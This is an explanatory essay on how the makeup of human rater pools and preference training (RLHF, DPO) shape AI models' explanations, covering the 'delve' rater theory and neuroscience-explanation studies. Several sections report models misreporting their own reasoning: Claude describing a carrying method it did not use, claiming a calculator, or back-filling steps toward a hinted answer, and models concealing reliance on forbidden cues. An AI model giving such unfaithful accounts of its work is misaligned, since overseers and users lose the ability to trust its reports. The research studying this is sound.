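# How the makeup of human rater pools shapes the way AI models explain themselves

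## How human ratings train a model, and what a faithful explanation is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. Their developers then train them further so that their answers suit the people who will read them. Part of this later training, called preference training, relies on human choices. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. Some raters are paid annotators, some are experts in a field such as medicine, and some are ordinary users who click on one of two replies. All the raters behind one dataset or training run form its rater pool.

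Models usually give reasons with their answers, so raters judge the explanations too. Raters differ in country, schooling, occupation and politics, and they may also prefer different styles of explanation, where style means how long, confident and technical an explanation is and what kinds of cause it mentions. A model trained on one pool's choices might therefore explain itself differently from a model trained on another's. An explanation can also please a rater without giving the real reason for the model's answer, so training on approval might favour pleasing explanations over true ones.

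### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for training a model on human ratings. The developer first trains the model on good example answers. This starting model then produces two candidate answers to each of many prompts, and a rater marks the one they prefer. The record of the rater's judgement contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

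The next step turns these choices into scores. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a number r, its reward, and makes the chance that raters prefer answer a to answer b depend on the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

If two answers have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, raters prefer it about 73% of the time. These chances depend only on the gap between the rewards. If p is the chance that raters prefer answer a to answer b, the formula gives r(a) − r(b) = log[p / (1 − p)].

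Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so the developer trains a second network to estimate them. This reward model is often a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until its rewards make the recorded choices as likely as possible. It can then score any number of new answers in place of the raters.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself to produce answers with high rewards, but charges it for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the starting model and π(y) for its probability under the model in training. The aim is to maximize

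average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The second term is the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the answers that the model in training produces. It is zero while the model behaves as it did at the start, and it grows as the model moves away. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example of the second problem. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that maximizes reward with no penalty will always give the first.

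With the penalty in place, the best possible model has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A larger β makes this factor grow more slowly, which keeps the model closer to where it began.

Rafailov and colleagues then noticed that one can read this formula backwards. If the trained model is the best response to some reward, its own probabilities reveal what that reward was: β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)], plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, and the separate reward model is no longer needed. The result is direct preference optimization (DPO), which for each chosen answer a and rejected answer b minimizes

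−log σ( β log[π(a) / π₀(a)] − β log[π(b) / π₀(b)] ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so in theory a change in the rater pool affects both in the same way.

### The same model with two rater pools

For a single pair of answers, a and b, the formulas imply that the odds of a over b after training equal the starting odds multiplied by [p / (1 − p)] raised to the power 1/β, where p is the share of raters who prefer a. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for perfectly executed RLHF or DPO.

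Suppose a model can explain an answer in two ways, one confident and one hedged, and starts out equally likely to use either. With β = 0.25, the power is 4. Raters prefer the confident explanation 70% of the time in pool A and 45% of the time in pool B. For pool A, the odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, and 2.33 to the fourth power is 29.6. Odds of 29.6 to 1 are a probability of 29.6 / 30.6, or about 97%. The same calculation gives the other rows. For a mixed pool, p is the weighted average of the two groups' shares, for instance 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65.

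| Rater pool | Share preferring the confident explanation (p) | Odds p / (1 − p) | Odds to the 4th power | Confident after training (β = 0.25) | Same pool at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 70% | 2.33 | 29.6 | 97% | 99.98% |
| Pool B | 45% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 31% | 12% |
| Half A, half B | 57.5% | 1.35 | 3.35 | 77% | 95% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 65% | 1.86 | 11.9 | 92% | 99.8% |

A difference of 25 percentage points between the pools becomes a difference of 66 points between the models. One model trained on an equal mix of the pools is confident 77% of the time, whereas two models trained separately on A and B would be confident 64% of the time on average. Pool B on its own leans towards hedging, but one rater from A for every four from B is enough to cancel that lean.

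A β of 0.25 is mild. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power or higher. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% in the ideal model. The model would reproduce the raters' own split only at β = 1. Slight leans also grow if many raters share them. Collecting more ratings cancels out independent errors but does not remove a shared lean. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a case in which some raters work under strain, moving the whole pool's preference from 50% to 53%. The reward gap is then only 0.12, yet at β = 0.1 the ideal model would use the favoured answer 77% of the time. Their figures are illustrative, and they measured no actual raters.

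The reward model cannot undo the mixing because it has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that when there are many possible answers, the learned reward ranks each by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking depends on how often people prefer an answer, not how much they need it. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which harms the poorer students far more than it benefits the majority. The same can happen to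 explanations. If specialists dominate a pool and find definitions tedious, the model learns to leave out definitions that novices need.

Real training falls well short of the percentages in the table. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested four open models of about seven billion parameters that had already undergone preference training. They counted how often each model assigned a higher probability to the answer raters preferred than to the one they rejected. The rate was 40% to 54%, depending on the model and on whether the count corrected for length. The ideal optimum would typically have reached 73% to 99%, so the shortfall ran from 19 to 59 percentage points. Part of the shortfall comes from length, because preferred answers tend to be longer and longer texts have lower probabilities. But the main finding was that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the starting model ranked in the wrong order.

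The pool matters even without full optimization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but its mathematics applies to any feature of an answer. Even under weak optimization, a feature becomes more common if it goes with higher reward among the answers that the starting model already gives. The shift is larger when those answers vary more in that feature, so a model that nearly always or nearly never hedges will hardly change. The table therefore shows the direction of the pool's effect and its full strength under ideal conditions. A forecast for an actual chatbot would also require data on how its starting model answers.

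Those habits have sources other than raters. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, point to the many human explanations in the text from which models first learn. They had three people examine GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two of the three found an explanation in 137 of the responses. Of these, 86 used examples or other illustrations and 79 listed contributing factors, as human explanations often do. A chatbot's frequent use of examples is therefore weak evidence about its raters. Attributing a habit to a rater pool requires comparing the model with its earlier version, before it was trained on ratings, or with an otherwise identical model trained on different people's ratings.

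### Faithful, plausible, persuasive, correct

Most later work on explanations relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led the model to its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They warned that researchers often confuse the two, though an explanation can have one quality without the other. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and so relies on reasoning the program never used. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and would fail a strict standard.

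Persuasiveness is close to plausibility, and some authors use the words interchangeably. Kunz and Kuhlmann borrow Herman's distinction between descriptive explanations, which aim to portray the model as exactly as possible, and persuasive ones, which their makers adapt to human preferences in order to build trust and understanding. The useful difference is that a plausible explanation seems reasonable to the reader, while a persuasive one makes the reader more willing to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

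Finally, correctness is about whether an explanation describes the world accurately. An explanation of why the sky is blue is correct if it gets the physics right, but it is faithful only if it accurately describes why the model gave that answer.

A model's explanation can be convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and published the analysis on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They found that the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other finds the last digit using something like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the result, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and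 then added the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. Kunz and Kuhlmann imagine someone who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 11 and explains that 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and that 1 + 10 is 11. The explanation matches the person's actual reasoning but is mathematically wrong, since multiplication comes first.

In the addition case, the model's explanation was probably unfaithful before any rater saw it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly and so developed its own methods. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts. Still, the case shows that a fluent, correct and ordinary explanation can misdescribe how the model got its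 answer, and that readers can't detect this from the text alone.

### What raters cannot see

The main reason to expect trouble is that a reward depends on the prompt and the text of the answer, not on the computation that produced the text. If a second model really did add by carrying the 1, and explained its result in the same words as Claude, a rater would have no basis for preferring either explanation, and a reward model would have to give both the same score. Preference training therefore has no direct way to encourage the faithful one.

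Before preference training became common, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human judgement measures plausibility instead. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) extended this concern to chatbots, arguing that the demand for user-friendly explanations may lead to less faithful ones. Theirs was a position paper and did not test this effect experimentally.

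Raters' inability to tell whether an explanation is faithful does not by itself mean that training on their approval makes explanations less faithful. If approval and faithfulness were unrelated, this training would change the style of explanations and leave their faithfulness to chance. For it to reduce faithfulness, faithful explanations must look worse to raters than unfaithful ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this stronger effect "faithfulness bias", in which a reward model favours explanations that sound plausible over explanations that are faithful.

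There is evidence that a reward model can prefer unfaithful explanations, at least where the true reason for an answer is embarrassing. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used prompts with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that swayed the model's answer. A faithful response mentioned the cue's influence and an unfaithful one left it out. Both gave the same answer, so a rule that checked only the final answer would have rewarded them equally. When GPT-4o acted as the reward model, it preferred the unfaithful responses overall, from 63% of the time for one reasoning model to 71% for another. Some of the prompts contained an instruction that mentioning the cue's influence would seem to break, which might explain the result, but the preference was also strong for two cues without such an instruction.

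Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, optimized responses for such preferences. In one of their two tasks, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to fill a blank with "he" or "she" in a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers drew 16 responses to each question and kept the one that a standard reward model scored highest. Stereotyped answers rose from 57% to 72%. The occupation's influence on the answers, measured by replacing it with a neutral word, grew from 8 percentage points to 21, but the share of explanations that acknowledged its role rose only from 23% to 30%.

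In the other task, the model received algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solution, with instructions not to look at it. The same selection raised accuracy from 75% to 94%, while admissions of using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. However, the book's contribution to accuracy also shrank slightly, from 19 points to 15, which weakens this result. The results of DPO training were more consistent. In seven of eight comparisons across the two tasks, the model's reliance on the forbidden information increased, while its acknowledgment of that information increased by less or decreased.

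Both studies used automatic judges instead of human raters, and in both of Ferreira and colleagues' tasks an honest explanation had to admit that the model had broken an instruction. A person might well mark down that admission too, and with good reason, since the model did disobey. But a rater can penalize the disobedience only when the explanation admits it. The results are weak evidence about ordinary questions, where the true reason for an answer may be dull but is seldom shameful.

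### Whether raters could reward faithfulness indirectly

The objection to the central argument is that raters do not need to see the computation if faithfulness correlates with something they can see or check. Shapira and colleagues' result implies that faithfulness will rise under light optimization if, among the starting model's answers, the more faithful explanations earn higher rewards on average, and fall if they earn lower ones. Which of these holds in practice may depend on the kind of question.

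Sometimes a rater knows enough about the model to catch a false report. Asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. A rater who knows it had none can reject that explanation without seeing the model's internal computation. For the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that the model had computed the root of 64 on the way to its answer, as its written steps indicated. In problems like this, where the model uses the steps to reach its answer, a rater who insists on sound steps may reward faithfulness without intending to. Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that people cannot judge faithfulness is a little too sweeping for these cases. It fits a third case much better. Given a hint about the answer to the cosine problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards and supplied intermediate steps that led to the hinted number, and a rater reading those steps cannot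 see that they were worked out backwards.

A more demanding check is whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, as it should if it gives the model's real reason. Researchers have built formal tests on this principle. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found the same for human participants, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers built the related questions. The explanations also made people more confident. So models' current explanations contain some information about how they behave, and a rater with time to ask follow-up questions could tell some of the better ones from the worse.

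In ordinary preference data, raters compare two answers to one prompt without asking follow-up questions, so they have to rely on first impressions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations that seem plausible help people predict a model's other answers. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. The explanation was therefore misleading about GPT-4, even though it was correct about Morocco. Across the study, how plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it let them predict the model's other answers, and the researchers concluded that training on human approval might not fix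 the problem. They tested only GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, which are both now old, but nothing newer shows that first impressions have become more reliable.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted, and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every explanation is false. Raters who rewarded whatever helped them decide would reward this system. Rewarding correct answers doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful either, and raters under time pressure accept some wrong answers as right.

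Even a helpful correlation may not last, because it holds for the starting model and training changes the model's computation as well as its text. An accurate explanation can become inaccurate without a word of it changing if training changes the process it describes.

Style and faithfulness may be linked, in which case the rater pool affects both. Suppose that in the example with β = 0.25, confident explanations are faithful 60% of the time and hedged ones 80%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that training leaves them unchanged. The starting model, which uses both styles equally, is then faithful 70% of the time. Training on pool A would lower this to 61%, and training on pool B would raise it to 74%, even though no rater in either pool considered faithfulness. If the 60% and 80% were swapped, pool A would produce the more faithful model, and the arithmetic of preference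 training can't show which case is real.

Two questions remain, and they need different evidence. The first is whether the rater pool shapes the style of explanations, which requires that groups of raters prefer different explanations and that a model trained on their choices learns those preferences. Testing this takes at least two pools but no knowledge of the model's internals. The second is whether training for approval makes explanations less faithful. A single pool, or even an automatic judge, is enough to test this, but the researcher needs an independent way to find out what led the model to its answer. Either effect could occur without the other. Pools could shape style without reducing faithfulness, and training for approval could reduce faithfulness at the same rate whoever the raters were. An experiment could test both by training the same starting model on different pools and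 measuring how faithful each version's explanations are. No published study appears to have done this, and the existing evidence tests each link separately.

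## Who the raters have been, and the claim that they taught ChatGPT to say "delve"

Most public information about the people who rate commercial models' answers comes from papers that the developers published between 2020 and 2022. The fullest account concerns InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Its paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Of those who gave a nationality, four were Filipino (22%), four were Bangladeshi (22%) and three were American (17%). Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had one rater each. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

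OpenAI chose these contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, looking for roughly 75% agreement when candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers to the same prompt. Candidates with unusual taste in answers were therefore less likely to be hired, whatever their country. While collecting training data, OpenAI also told the raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. It reversed this order only for the final evaluation of the models, for which its guidance listed clear language as a sign of helpfulness and warned against long, rambling answers. A style that such a pool rewards may therefore come from the instructions as easily as from the raters' backgrounds.

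Anthropic described the preference data for its first assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documents of six model families, all of the raters lived in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic recruited them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later on Upwork. It kept the most prolific workers, let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and, unlike OpenAI, did not screen them for agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI thus published work in the same year based on very different pools, but comparing their models wouldn't reveal what difference the pools made, because the companies also used different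 starting models, instructions and prompts.

Headcounts can also mislead, because a few people often do most of the work. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a similar imbalance at Anthropic, where about 50 of 324 American crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts to provoke harmful answers. The InstructGPT survey counted each respondent once, however many answers they had ranked. If one of the four Filipinos did a fifth of the ranking, that person's habits mattered more than the percentages suggest, and those habits may not have been typical of the Philippines.

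After 2022 the developers disclosed much less. Chalkidis found nothing further about raters in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but gave neither the number of raters nor their demographics. Google wrote that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for certain data projects, but did not make clear whether these included preference ratings. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen do not describe how the companies recruited raters. Anthropic confirmed, for Claude 3 and Claude 4, that workers on several data platforms choose between model outputs. The disclosures for recent models lack the basic description of raters that the InstructGPT survey gave, and they also omit each person's share of the ratings.

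The work has also changed. Harder tasks call for better-educated raters. WebGPT's contractors, for example, usually had a degree and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. By 2025, "AI tutors" were being recruited on a large scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes hundreds and sometimes thousands of advertisements for them on LinkedIn in South Africa. These advertisements are evidence of demand for this labour, but not of who gets the work or which models they rate.

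AI models do a growing share of the rating. In one common method, a model compares answers against a written list of principles, and its judgments replace human choices in training. Chalkidis reports that most of the data for training models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 was already model-generated. Because developers trained the AI judges partly on earlier human choices, the preferences of an early rater pool could persist in the judges' ratings.

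### The rise of a word

The best-known theory linking a rater pool to a model's style concerns the word "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical research database, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause, such as a new disease. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the words that it used more than the human authors had. Twenty-one words passed both tests. The table gives occurrences per million words for four of them. The 2024 figures run to early May.

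| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | Abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 | Abstracts by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.4 | 183 | 23 |
| delve | 0.58 | 8.5 | 19 | 18 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45 | 60 | 1,049 |

"Delves" became almost 70 times as common in four years. "Delve into" became more common in journalism too. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) reports that in a large collection of online news, the phrase stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 occurrences per million words from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.7 in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

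The last two columns are hard to explain by the raters' dialect. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, used "delves" an eighth as often as ChatGPT-3.5 and "underscores" 17 times as often, and no dialect changes that fast. OpenAI may have hired different raters or corrected the model deliberately, or the raters may have tired of "delves". Part of the gap may also be an artefact, because GPT-4o-mini worked from summaries that ChatGPT-3.5 had written.

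### The claim about African raters

In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Nine days later, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that African workers had passed their vocabulary on to the models. He wrote that AI companies had outsourced training work to Africa, and that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory". Ugwuanyi quotes Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, who wondered whether Nigerian raters were also the reason ChatGPT's emails were overly polite.

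The theory depends on "delve" being unusually common in the raters' English, and there is no good evidence that it is. In Ugwuanyi's news collection, "delve into" was most frequent in Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Juzek and Ward checked their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common.

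Neither check is decisive. The samples in the International Corpus contain about a million words each, and "delve" occurs only once or twice per million words in ordinary text such as Wikipedia and news, so a country whose people used it twice as often could easily go unnoticed. The news collection is far larger, but it contains journalism rather than business English, and some of its articles were written after ChatGPT appeared. Hern's narrower claim about business English could still be true, but so far it is only an assertion.

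The theory also requires that enough of the raters were African. The InstructGPT survey recorded one Zimbabwean and no Nigerians or Kenyans. That does not rule out a larger African share, since about half of the contractors did not answer and ChatGPT's own raters may have been different people. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but identifying toxic text is a different job from choosing the better of two answers. The published figures are just as consistent with an Asian version of the theory, in which Asian raters taught ChatGPT a word that is common in Asian news, and neither version has been tested.

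Hern and Willison also described different mechanisms. In Hern's account, workers wrote example answers for the model to imitate, whereas in Willison's they voted for the better of two responses. Developers use both kinds of work, and a word could enter a model through either. Researchers have since tested only the second, which is preference training.

### Models before and after preference training

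OpenAI has not released a version of ChatGPT from before its preference training, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama models instead. In the 2024 study, they measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. The base model, trained only to predict text, predicted the human abstracts slightly better than ChatGPT's. The chat model, which had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training, was clearly better at predicting ChatGPT's. Some part of the later training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing, though the measure could not isolate individual words.

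*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and Instruct, which Meta had trained further for use as an assistant. Each version wrote continuations of the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, producing more than two million words. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51 in Instruct, and "underscore" as a verb rose from 4 to 125. Of the 32 words that researchers had previously listed as overused by language models, 28 were more common in Instruct.

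This is fairly strong evidence that the later stages of training cause the overuse. It is weaker evidence that preference training does, because Instruct was also trained on example answers and for safety. Juzek and Ward argue that neither is known to produce such vocabulary. Even if preference training is the cause, we can infer little from Llama about whether the words came from any country's English, because Meta has not disclosed who its raters were and much of the later training data came from other models.

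### Asking people to choose

If raters caused the overuse, people like them should prefer texts that contain the overused words. For the 2024 study, ChatGPT-3.5 rewrote abstracts in two versions, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. The researchers asked 201 people in India which they preferred. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. This preference came from pairs in which one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, where participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. On the remaining pairs, they slightly favoured the versions with the overused words, but that difference was not significant either.

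The one direct test of "delve" went against the theory, but it was a poor test. Juzek and Ward decided to separate the "delve" pairs only after designing the experiment, and just 607 usable ratings remained for all the pairs that mattered. ChatGPT also wrote awkwardly when it had to include particular words, as in one abstract whose findings "surpass previous knowledge". Most importantly, many people by then recognized "delve" as a mark of AI writing. ChatGPT's original raters worked before the word became notorious, so nobody can now recreate their reaction to it.

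The 2025 experiment avoided some of these problems. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without instructions about vocabulary. Juzek and Ward discarded every version that contained "delve" or another of the 21 notorious words. They scored the rest by how heavily they used words that are more common in Instruct's writing than in the base model's. They then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract that were similar in length, which gave 30 pairs. To resemble the workforce that AI companies are thought to use, they recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. They excluded almost half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the higher-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

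The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest by calling it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them and all the choices concerned the same 30 pairs. They added a regression to allow for this dependence, but the significance they report from it is for whether the share choosing the high-scoring version differs from zero, not from 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce. The results for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase in Llama, also fit the theory poorly. When the high-scoring version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Perhaps "nuanced" had also become conspicuous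 by then.

The preference is small, but if it is real, preference training would magnify it. In the ideal case, a 52.4% preference becomes 72% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Actual training magnifies preferences less than this, and the paired abstracts differed in many words at once, so the preference for any single word must be smaller still. The calculation shows that raters could have caused the overuse with a preference too faint for them to notice, but not that they did.

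The experiments provide no evidence on whether the raters' country affects their choices. Neither included a comparison group, and the two studies can't be compared with each other because the Indian and the mainly African participants judged different texts. A proper test would give the same pairs of texts to people in Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines, Britain and the United States, and check whether their choices differ.

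Juzek and Ward suggest two explanations that do not involve dialect. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the 21 words were becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so the models may have accelerated a change already under way among younger writers. Alternatively, raters who skim an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality, whatever country they are from. The second possibility matters more for how models explain themselves, because a rater who takes "intricate" as a sign of expertise might also accept a learned-sounding reason without checking it.

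Working conditions might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain changes what raters reward, but this has not yet been tested. If they are right, colleagues under the same pressure would change in the same way, so checking whether raters agree would not reveal the shift.

### Who should be in the pool

Suppose a future experiment found that Nigerian raters favour "delve" and American raters do not. Whether the model's use of the word was a fault would depend on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles, which developers often mix without saying so.

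Raters may serve to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to examine. The best raters for this role are those who best predict what the designers would choose, and the designers may overrule any rating they disagree with. OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers fits this role. On this view, "delve" is an error if the researchers would not have written it, and they may remove it.

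Raters' second role is to provide evidence. For a factual question, such as whether an explanation of a disease is correct, the pool should consist of people who know the subject. When the question is what a community thinks, such as whether readers find an explanation clear, the raters need no special knowledge but should resemble that community. Forty contractors, about half of them from two countries, would be a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, and so would a pool made up only of Americans. Disagreement among experts on a factual question suggests that someone is wrong, but disagreement among readers may be what the developer needs to measure, and a majority vote would hide it.

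Finally, raters may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares such a pool to a small legislature. No individual contractor has this authority, but a group might if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their choices. The early commercial pools met neither condition. Research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment recruit more deliberately across countries, and some developers count the votes of ordinary users, but people who happen to vote on a website are not a representative sample. Anthropic wrote in 2022 that researchers alone should not decide how AI models behave, and suggested that an independent organization might collect the ratings.

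Coyne advises using different raters and rules for different qualities of an answer. Specialists could judge whether an explanation is correct, intended readers could judge whether it is clear, and a representative group could decide how cautious models should sound on disputed questions. Faithfulness depends on facts about the model, so none of these groups can reliably judge it from the text alone. Judging it would require someone with the means to investigate the model itself.

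## How novices and experts judge explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and four colleagues tested whether readers accept an expert-sounding reason without checking it. They asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings on a scale from −3 to 3. Some explanations were good, and others merely repeated the finding in different words. Each also had a version with a remark about the brain that added nothing to the reasoning.

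*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of the 18 items, which concerns the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one is that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. The added remark attributes the curse to frontal lobe circuitry that brain scans have linked to self-knowledge. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why people overestimate rather than underestimate how many others know the fact.

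Weisberg's team ran the experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. Each novice and expert rated both good and circular explanations, either all with irrelevant neuroscience or all without it. Because there were few students, each rated all four kinds. Every group preferred the good explanations, and Väth and colleagues give the original averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones. Irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations. It didn't raise experts' ratings of these, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations. So a rater pool of novices would have rewarded irrelevant neuroscience, while a pool of neuroscientists would have penalized it, at least in good explanations. Taking a course in the subject didn't make the students judge like experts, though 22 students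 are too few to generalize from.

### How well the effect has held up

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments with a total of 13,088 participants and found that adding neuroscience raised ratings by a small amount on average, a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, an explanation with neuroscience would outscore an equally good one without it about 57% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because studies that found an effect appear to have been more likely to be published. Results also varied so widely that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a slight preference against neuroscience to a strong preference for it.

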